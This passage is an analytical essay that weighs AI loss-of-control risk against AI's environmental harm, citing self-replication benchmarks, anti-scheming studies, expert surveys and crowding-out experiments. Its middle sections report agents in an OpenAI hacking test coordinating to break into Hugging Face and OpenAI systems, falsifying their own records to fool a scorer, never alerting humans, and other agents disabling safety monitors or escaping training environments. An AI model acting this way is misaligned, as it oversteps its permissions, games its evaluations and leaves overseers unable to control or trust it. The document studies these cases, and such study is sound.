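The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested abilities that an AI system would need to copy itself and keep running outside its developer's control. In *RepliBench* (2025), Black, Stickland and colleagues divided this into steps: obtaining the model's files, finding computers to run them on, getting money, and keeping the copy going. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but on only 9 when the hardest versions were used. Models could rent cloud computers, for example, but struggled to pass identity checks. The institute concluded that the models didn't yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. Newer models are much more capable, so this conclusion is out of date.

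In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI studied how situational awareness affects models' behaviour. They measured how often models took covert actions, such as withholding information or deliberately underperforming, and then trained the models to reason through written rules against deception before acting. After this training, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%.

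However, the models' written reasoning often included statements that the situation looked like a test. The researchers found that covert actions were less common when this awareness was stronger. Part of the improvement may therefore be limited to situations that look like tests. This makes a good test result weaker evidence that a model will behave well elsewhere, though it doesn't show that the models have hidden long-term goals.

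### The Hugging Face break-in

In early July 2026, OpenAI started running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code, or "flag". OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. It ran them without some of the safeguards used in its public products, to measure the most the models could do.

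Many of the tasks may have been impossible by the permitted method. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one of them left a note asking other agents for help. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that over the next five days about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI. Two of them work for METR and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

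The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One sent hundreds of assignments to others, which delegated parts of the work. The agents adopted rules for claiming a job or vetoing a plan, and some ended their own runs so that the rest could learn from the result. They also ignored each other's requests and overwrote each other's work. Even so, Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have.

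OpenAI states in its technical report that between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials for other systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also attacked OpenAI's own network, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a cluster of research computers. The company says none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

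OpenAI had missed several chances to prevent the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were doing the same, and the people on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and restarted its tests three days later. The leaders of the response hadn't understood that the agents were working together.

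The attack ended partly by luck. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think some unrelated process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI didn't know that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, after an alert about activity on its network.

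It then stopped the tests, locked away the main model involved and paused some of its training. It also extended its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning, which hadn't covered these tests. Staff who receive the most serious alerts are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues used an AI system to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest period. Of these, 97 showed interest in the program that would score their answers, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in credentials or infrastructure more broadly. An agent could have several motives, and 21 mentioned helping other agents.

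The agents took an interest in the scorer because of a mistake. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags, and the attack did not improve their scores.

Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. When one agent suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the idea because it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent complied. But Wijk and colleagues found no agent that alerted a human, and only three to six that considered it.

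Some agents also falsified the records of their own actions. The investigators found this in about 7% of the transcripts, always in small experiments. The agents did it to fool the automated scorer, and the investigators found little reasoning about hiding from people.

These findings are limited because the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them very long. The same model ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they can't rule out that it misled them.

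### Other incidents in 2026

There have been other break-ins. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during tests, and Google and Meta later acknowledged unauthorised access by their models. All three companies traced their cases to misconfigured test environments that left the models connected to the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. After reviewing its own agents' activity, OpenAI notified more than 100 outside organisations that might have been affected.

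Incidents continued after OpenAI tightened its controls. In September, one of its agents got online from a training environment and ran for two and a half hours before the company stopped it (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). In October, two OpenAI agents disabled or weakened tools meant to catch misbehaviour, and the company said it had no satisfying explanation (TechCentral.ie, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*). On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*).

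An October experiment by Trajectory Labs, a research company, shows how much instructions can matter. It gave agents an impossible task, to find official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. About 40 agents then probed the live website of Epoch AI, the organisation behind the real problems, for confidential information. Nobody had told them to hack anything, but the experiment was designed to push them. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch AI couldn't confirm. This account comes from *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, an article on the Russian site andreyex.ru that relays a report by BleepingComputer.

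METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many agents ran without incident, which only the companies could count.

### Whether these were just security failures

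A sceptic can accept all these facts and still see ordinary security failures in which the intruder was an AI agent. Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, argues that in three of the four stories behind the year's headlines, the weak point was infrastructure that technology departments already manage. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises missed warnings. The agents also showed no malice. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). The agents were working to pass a test, and people eventually stopped them.

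OpenAI's later experiments give this reading some support. Its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT. The company's current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The model behind most of the attack was a prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborative, and never meant to release.

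But poor configuration explains only how the agents could reach real systems, not why they attacked them. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced it. Better network security would have contained that behaviour without removing its cause.

A system that breaks into a company to improve its test score is doing, on a small scale, what Carlsmith worried about, so its lack of malice doesn't help the sceptic either. As for people stopping the agents, OpenAI took a week after the break-in to discover its own involvement. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI systems can do.

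The hundredfold reduction is encouraging, though OpenAI measured it after the fact, on a behaviour it already knew about. A few failures may also be enough to cause an attack when agents can share what they find. One agent started the main message board and one found the Hugging Face credentials, and more than 90% of the agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in.

### What the evidence adds to the five premises

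These tests and incidents give the most support to the second premise, that goals are hard to specify and verify. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking ability, but its agents pursued a passing score by forbidden means. The results on test awareness support the claim that goals are hard to verify. The evidence also supports the first premise in narrow fields such as hacking, though METR's tests of judgement suggest that current models are still well short of people in other fields.

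The evidence on the third premise is mixed. The agents sought credentials and control of computers because these might help with many different tasks, much as the theory of instrumental goals predicts. But the theory also predicts that systems will avoid shutdown. Some agents, after others pressed them, gave up their own runs to help the group. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some waited for it to return.

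The incidents also don't show that any agent had a lasting goal of its own, since the agents' aims came from the test they were taking. But an effort can continue after the agents that began it have stopped. The agent that started the message board handed its notes to another with more time left, and on 19 July agents running on a different model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. People who look only for a single system with a lasting goal could miss this.

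The incidents barely test the fourth premise, that a system could win against people trying to stop it, because for most of July nobody was trying to stop the agents. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created within the first hours of 20 July. They had shut down the known versions of the model family by 23 July, and found and shut down one more on 29 July. Agents that could copy themselves to computers elsewhere would be much harder to stop.

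The episode does not support the fifth premise, because the companies could replace the stolen credentials and rebuild the computers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls it a "significant loss of control", and OpenAI's staff did lose control of some of their machines for a time. On Stix and colleagues' scale, though, it is much closer to a deviation than to strict loss of control. Nothing suggests that it killed anyone. If severity means harm already done, pollution from the power stations that supply data centres is probably the worse of the two.

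Anyone who ranks the threats by expected harm has to decide how far such evidence should move their estimate. Suppose that someone gave the second premise a 40% chance, given the first, and had an overall estimate of 5%. If the incidents raise that 40% to 60% and leave the other steps alone, then

$$5\% \times \frac{60\%}{40\%} = 7.5\%.$$

That is a substantial change, but most of the disagreement about extinction comes from steps that the incidents hardly touch.

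### Developers' ratings of their own models

AI companies also publish ratings of how dangerous their models are. In *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 announcement, OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest on its scale. OpenAI also calls the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" and says that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. However, a rating for hacking ability measures what a model could do, not how likely people are to lose control of it.

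Anthropic also estimates how much AI speeds up the company's progress, which matters because faster progress leaves less time to correct mistakes. Its documentation for Haiku 5.5 reported a speed-up of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR studied the company's internal data between August and October and put the figure near 2, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with great uncertainty. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a comment by Ajeya Cotra of METR that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

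The companies have reasons to set these ratings too high or too low. A high rating can delay a product or invite regulation, but it also advertises the model as powerful, which is part of Bender's complaint about their warnings. Outside reviews are only a partial check, because the companies control access. Anthropic, which was preparing to go public during METR's study, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

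OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from the Hugging Face investigation, which didn't cover how well OpenAI responded. METR and Redwood took no payment, and Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the redactions they mark, OpenAI cut nothing important to their conclusions. The basic facts of that case are harder to dismiss as publicity than a company's rating of its own product, because Hugging Face discovered and announced the break-in before OpenAI knew of its own involvement.

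## Expert surveys and forecasts that compare the risks

Researchers have asked people who study AI for their best judgement of how likely a catastrophe is, because electricity figures and records of break-ins don't give that probability. Most surveys cover only one danger, so they can't be used to rank two. The main exception is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), by a team led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland. It reports how 272 experts rated 24 AI risks, including environmental harm and misalignment, on one scale.

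### Three rounds and two scenarios

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then decide whether to change their own answers. This lets good arguments spread without giving extra weight to the most senior expert. Experts gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October they saw charts of the whole panel's ratings and the written comments, and could revise their ratings. They repeated this step in November, and 214 experts completed all three rounds.

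For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was between late 2025 and late 2030. A result of 12% means that experts put an average of 12 points on the catastrophic level.

Experts considered two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI's risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible, cost-effective efforts to address those risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept that description short and acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

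The catastrophic level covers ten types of harm, each with its own threshold. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would financial losses above $100 billion, the ecological devastation of a continent, or permanent authoritarian rule. According to the instructions that MIT FutureTech published with the data, experts had to rate a risk that could cause several types of harm at the highest level any of them reached, so a risk could count as catastrophic without killing anyone.

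### The order depends on the scenario and the category

The study's closest category to loss of control is AI misalignment, which covers systems that act against human goals or values. "Dangerous capabilities" is broader, covering abilities such as deception, hacking and self-copying, whether the harm comes from a misaligned system, a criminal or an accident. Environmental harm roughly means damage from AI's environmental footprint.

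| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | Catastrophe by 2030, with mitigations | Experts who claimed expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 120 |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 125 |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 34 |

The misalignment figure for business as usual is the sum of the 9% and the 8-point drop that Saeri and colleagues report. The 17% for environmental harm is less reliable than the other figures because it comes from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, a trade news article that gets another of the study's results wrong.

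In the study, misalignment and environmental harm rank equally under business as usual, and dangerous capabilities rank above both. With mitigations, environmental harm matches dangerous capabilities, and misalignment ranks below them. Someone could therefore quote the study accurately to place environmental harm higher, by comparing it with misalignment after mitigations, or lower, by comparing it with dangerous capabilities under business as usual.

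Misalignment is a better match for loss of control than dangerous capabilities, but not a perfect one. One panellist's example of misalignment was a coding agent that deletes part of a company's database, which few people would call a loss of control. The figure for dangerous capabilities includes the deliberate use of AI to build weapons, and the study does not separate this from systems acting on their own. Passive loss of control has its own category, "loss of human agency and autonomy", which experts put between 5 and 10% with mitigations.

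The drop between the scenarios may matter more than what remains. Mitigations cut the misalignment figure by 8 points, or almost half. They cut the environmental figure by 5 points, or less than a third, if PPC Land's number is right. These drops suggest that extra effort would do more to reduce misalignment than environmental harm, which contradicts the common assumption that environmental harm is the problem people know how to fix. A panellist gave one possible reason, that nobody is likely to tackle environmental harm in the current political situation.

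However, the study can't establish that misalignment is more tractable. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost, and they point out that a risk with a higher starting figure has more room to fall. An expert who imagined governments forcing AI companies to slow down would also have recorded a large drop in misalignment risk, but that policy is far more ambitious than making data centres efficient.

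All the experts also answered a simpler question, choosing up to three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. Environmental harm wasn't among the five most common choices. PPC Land reports that 18% chose misalignment, but this figure may be unreliable because the same passage wrongly names fraud and scams as the top concern. If every expert had chosen three risks, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5% of experts on average.

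That question has the advantage that the same people considered both threats, but the answers depend on who was on the panel. People tend to worry about what they study, and nearly half the panel claimed expertise in misalignment, compared with only one in eight in environmental harm.

### How far to trust the study

Experts gave probabilities only for risks in which they claimed expertise, so different, though overlapping, groups rated misalignment and environmental harm. Each group may have exaggerated the risk it specializes in, and nobody knows which exaggerated more. A difference between the two averages could therefore reflect differences between the groups as well as between the risks.

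The environmental group was also the smallest of the 24. For dangerous capabilities, Saeri and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 16.9 to 26.4%, or about 4.75 points either side of the average. The width of such an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of raters. If the environmental experts disagreed with one another as much as that group did, their interval would extend about

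$$4.75 \times \sqrt{\frac{120}{34}} \approx 8.9$$

points either side. Experts probably disagreed less in the scenario with mitigations, where the averages are lower. Even so, the gap between 12% and 9% is too small to show that the panel really considered environmental harm more likely to be catastrophic.

An average can also hide disagreement among experts. If a quarter of the misalignment experts had said 50% and the rest 6%, the average would have been 17%, even though none of them gave that estimate. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, and listed misalignment among the risks with the sharpest disagreement.

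Recruitment may have pushed all the figures up. The team invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them took part. Others nominated themselves through a public form. People who volunteer for a long survey about AI risk are probably more worried than those who ignore it.

Experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations, including exposure to toxic content, which would hardly kill a million people in five years. When a form offers five boxes, people tend to put something in each of them, and a few points of habit look the same as a few points of belief. The business-as-usual results are stranger still. Eighteen risks had a chance of at least 10%. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least

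$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 85\%.$$

Saeri and colleagues rightly warn against this calculation because the risks are probably linked. But even a much lower total would mean that the panel expected catastrophe to be fairly common.

Part of the explanation is the study's low threshold of $100 billion, about a thousandth of what the world economy produces in a year. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic, even in a future that went well for almost everybody.

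The same threshold may explain how environmental harm reached 12% even though data centres' direct emissions are far too small to cause a global catastrophe. Aczel and colleagues' figures imply that AI will emit about half a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2025 and 2030. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that each tonne does $190 of damage. AI's emissions would therefore do roughly $95 billion of damage, nearly enough to count as catastrophic, and the damage from all data centres' emissions would be well above the threshold. Most of that damage would come long after 2030, and no one knows how many panellists counted it. Still, an expert could have given environmental harm a high rating without expecting anything worse than the growth the IEA already projects.

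The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri et al.) argues that most risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". The frameworks it cites are for dams. Dam engineers can study the ground, the concrete and a long record of failures, while the panel was giving opinions about events with few or no precedents. The comparison is a fair reason to want more safety work, but it makes the panel's estimates seem better supported than they are.

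The study's age affects its ratings of the two threats differently. Experts finished rating in November 2025, eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. One panellist called it conservative to expect that models would reliably complete tasks of 40 to 80 hours by 2030. METR found in November 2026 that the best models could already finish tasks of about a working week, but only about half the time. The same panel would probably rate misalignment higher today. Data centres have also grown quickly since the ratings, but most forecasts already included that growth.

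### Estimates of extinction

The gap between the threats is much wider in estimates of the chance of extinction. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 1,000 from climate change, and 1 in 1,000 from other environmental damage. He warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If the AI estimate were three times too high and the climate estimate three times too low, the risk from AI would still be about eleven times the risk from climate change, down from a hundred times.

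Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 covers climate change from all causes. Data centres will produce about 1% of fossil carbon dioxide emissions in 2030, so a proportional share of that risk would be 1 in 100,000. This calculation is crude, but it shows that his comparison understates the gap between the risk from losing control of AI and the risk from AI's own contribution to climate change.

Ord's numbers and the Delphi results don't contradict each other. The Delphi panel considered harm above a fairly low threshold within five years, while Ord considered the permanent ruin of humanity within a hundred. Environmental damage can easily cost $100 billion but has few plausible routes to extinction. Loss of control has a more direct route, if Carlsmith's premises are right. Loss of control therefore ranks higher relative to environmental harm as the threshold rises.

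Ord's estimates are one person's judgement, and others dispute his estimate for AI the most. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tested such judgements in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions about politics and economics) for persuading each other. The median expert on AI put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Neither group changed its view much after months of argument. The forecasters gave separate figures for AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens but not for climate change, so the tournament's results can't be used to rank the two threats.

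The tournament's participants also estimated the chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030, and Saeri and colleagues quote estimates from 0.01% to 0.35%. That outcome is far worse than the million deaths used in the Delphi study, which explains much of the difference between the two groups' estimates. Saeri and colleagues also mention research showing that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

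The superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did, which is a reason not to assume they were right about the risk. Their median prediction was that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035. The experts predicted 2030, and AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. But people can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

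In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. One group of respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median answer was 5%. Another group, asked about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. An outcome can't be more likely to happen from one cause than from all causes combined, so the answers make sense only as rough impressions that the wording can easily shift. AI Impacts did not ask for a comparable estimate for environmental damage.

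### Whether such numbers should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from records of millions of drivers, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike because they understand how asteroids move. For extinction caused by AI, there are no past cases to count and no accepted theory from which to calculate a probability, so the estimates are personal judgements expressed as numbers.

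Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that a good record on ordinary questions shows skill at judging tiny probabilities. A standard way to score forecasts shows why. If an event's true probability is $p$ and a forecaster says $q$, the expected penalty for being wrong, on top of what a perfect forecaster would suffer, is

$$(q-p)^2.$$

A forecaster who says 60% when the true probability is 50% gets an extra penalty of 0.01. One who says 1% when the true probability is 1 in 10,000 overstates the risk a hundredfold, but gets an extra penalty of only about 0.0001. A forecaster could make that second mistake for years and still have an excellent score. So the superforecasters' 0.38% might be far too high or far too low, and no one could tell from their record.

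People can't check the 3% and 0.38% figures against past cases, which is a strong argument against treating them as findings. The same argument applies equally to the Delphi study's 12% for environmental harm. Environmental harm is better measured, but the panel's 12% is a judgment rather than a measurement.

In a 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal, two long-standing critics of apocalyptic claims in environmentalism object to using extinction as the standard. They say they have no special expertise in AI. They want people to examine how a disaster would happen instead of starting from a probability. Their example is a 2025 study of extinction scenarios by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there aren't enough warheads to kill everyone, so an event that might kill billions of people did not meet the standard.

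According to the essay, RAND did find it plausible that AI could cause extinction by secretly making huge quantities of potent greenhouse gases. The essay reasonably asks why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry couldn't also build more warheads. The scenario also involves both threats, because the AI would have escaped control and climate change would cause the deaths.

The two writers sensibly prefer to judge AI by plausible catastrophes, particularly those that people might cause with it. But the Delphi panel did judge catastrophes, and its results depended heavily on the threshold. A definition that counts both a year of unemployment for a million engineers and the death of a million people as catastrophes doesn't help a government choose between them. A threshold between $100 billion and extinction, such as the death of a tenth of humanity, would be more useful for comparing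 environmental harm with loss of control. Apparently nobody has asked one panel about both threats using such a threshold.

The best reply to the critics is that governments can't avoid acting on a probability. A government that spends nothing on preventing loss of control is acting as if the chance were close to zero, and that guess has no better basis than anyone else's. Writing the estimate down at least lets others dispute it. Narayanan and Kapoor propose choosing policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates instead. This is good advice where such policies exist, but it doesn't settle how to divide a fixed budget between two risks.

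A rough calculation shows how much the probability matters there. Bressler's estimate implied that one year of data centre emissions at the 2030 level could cause about 86,000 deaths over the century. Suppose that a government could either prevent all of those deaths or, for the same money, pay for safety research that removes 1% of the risk of extinction from AI. With eight billion people alive, the two choices save equally many lives on average if the probability of extinction is $p$, where

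$$p \times 0.01 \times 8 \times 10^9 = 86{,}000, \qquad p \approx 0.1\%.$$

Ord, the median AI researcher and both groups in the tournament gave numbers above 0.1%, so all of them would choose the research, even though their estimates differ by up to a factor of 26. Richards and colleagues, who call extinction by rogue AI extremely unlikely, might not choose it. If the research removed only 0.01% of the risk, $p$ would have to be about 11%, and even Ord would choose to cut the emissions. The ranking therefore depends as much on how well the research works as on the probability of extinction. The probability gets most of the attention, and no survey described here measured how well the research works.

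### Public opinion

Polls show what people worry about, which affects what politicians do, but they are very weak evidence about the size of a danger. In April 2023 YouGov asked Americans about several possible causes of human extinction. Just over half were concerned about climate change and 46% about AI. Similar shares of the public were therefore concerned about the two threats, whereas Ord's estimates of them differed by a factor of a hundred. YouGov asked about climate change in general, not about AI's contribution to it.

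A 2025 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked American adults about AI's own environmental impact. About four in ten were extremely or very concerned about it, a larger share than for air travel or meat production. Aviation causes more than 2% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from energy, at least ten times AI's share in 2025, so the public's order is wrong as a ranking of present climate damage. Some of the worry may instead be about AI's growth or a data centre planned nearby, which are both reasonable concerns.

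## Studies of whether attention to one risk displaces the other

Polls measure how worried people are, but they can't show whether worry about one danger reduces worry about another. Many critics of the 2023 extinction warnings thought it did. This claim, known as crowding out, holds that people take attention or money from one risk when they give it to another. If this is true, warning people about loss of control takes attention or money away from the environmental harm of data centres, and vice versa. Crowding out would make it harder to avoid choosing between the two threats, but it wouldn't show which is larger.

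### The complaint and its mirror image

The best-known version of the complaint is Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, published in June 2023, shortly after the Center for AI Safety's statement. It argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also objected that a narrow group of executives and technologists was dominating the conversation while others were left out. It concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", which the philosopher Huw Price quotes in his reply, *Big bang, low bar*.

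Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, said that month that a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was hijacking attention from the problems regulation needed to solve. *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (Meyer, 2023) reported on a speech she gave in Berlin and listed bias, disinformation and mass surveillance as the harms she thought people were neglecting. She also told the Thomson Reuters Foundation, in an interview published by Malay Mail (2023), that meaningful regulation would come from the people most at risk of harm. In October, Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, argued that putting hypothetical harms first shifts "the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

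None of the harms on Meyer's list is environmental, but Richards and colleagues warned in their *Noema* essay that making extinction by AI a global priority would probably distract people from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises. They wrote that this might happen because people and institutions have finite attention and people take cues from one another about what deserves it, so the public tends to concentrate on a few things at once. The psychologist Elke Weber had similarly suggested in 2010 that each person has a "finite pool of worry". Some writers have since argued that Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, is such a gripping threat that people worry too little about climate change, which has no such villain.

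Finite attention doesn't by itself produce crowding out. Let $T$ be all the attention that people pay to AI's harms, $E$ the part that goes to extinction and $P$ the part that goes to everything else. Then $P = T - E$, and extra attention to extinction changes the rest by

$$\frac{dP}{dE} = \frac{dT}{dE} - 1.$$

If the total attention people give to AI's harms is fixed, every hour spent on extinction is an hour lost to the other harms. If an hour spent on extinction raises the total by more than an hour, perhaps by drawing attention from sport or celebrity news, the other harms gain attention. The dispute is therefore about whether the total grows, and by how much, which people can only settle with data.

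People who fear extinction make the reverse complaint, that present-day harms draw attention away from the larger danger. Yudkowsky has said that "modern small issues" derailed the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. He meant present-day harms in general, but the argument also applies to electricity and water use. Fixing a lesser harm may leave the larger danger in place, since a data centre that runs entirely on wind power could still house a system nobody can control. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), by a group that studies how algorithms affect society, argues that the case for putting extinction first already influences how resources are allocated.

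Others deny that people have to choose. Brauner and Chan's August 2023 *Time* article, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues assessed each premise of the distraction argument and found the argument largely unsupported. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in that conclusion.

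### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best test of whether attention to one AI risk displaces attention to another in individual people. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain, and nobody took part in more than one.

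One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that answers would reflect the content rather than the tone.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first experiment asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it, which the researchers called "capability". Answers to this question might mix probability with severity, so the second experiment asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third experiment asked all three questions.

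The table gives the effects of the existential headlines. The adjusted p-value is roughly the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the correction, about three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck even if none of the effects existed.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect (points) | Adjusted p-value |
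|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
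| Immediate risks: likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about existential risks made people somewhat more worried about those risks. Only one of the seven estimates of their effect on worry about immediate risks is negative, which is the direction we would expect if one worry crowded out the other. That estimate comes from the second experiment, where people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, or about 5% of the scale's width.

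That drop didn't reappear in the larger third experiment. Its estimate was +0.11 (unadjusted p = 0.45), which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. On those figures, a small displacement is still possible, but one as large as 0.42 isn't plausible. The two results differ by more than would usually happen by chance. One possible reason is that people rated a single statement of each kind in the second experiment and all the statements in the third.

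In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if one of them could end humanity, so they probably weren't judging impact by the number of lives lost.

Hoes and Gilardi name bias, misinformation, job losses and ethical problems as harms. They don't mention environmental harm, so applying their results to data centres assumes that people think about electricity and water much as they think about bias. That seems reasonable for AI's own footprint, because a frightening story about one effect of a technology can easily make people suspicious of its other effects. It's less reasonable for climate change as a whole, which was what worried Richards and colleagues. Hoes and Gilardi did ask how important people found other societal issues, but their article doesn't report the answers.

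The experiments also don't settle the reverse complaint, that stories about immediate harms make people less afraid of extinction. One group read only about immediate harms, so its answers could show whether this happens, but the article gives effect sizes only for the existential headlines. There is no reason to assume the effect is the same in both directions.

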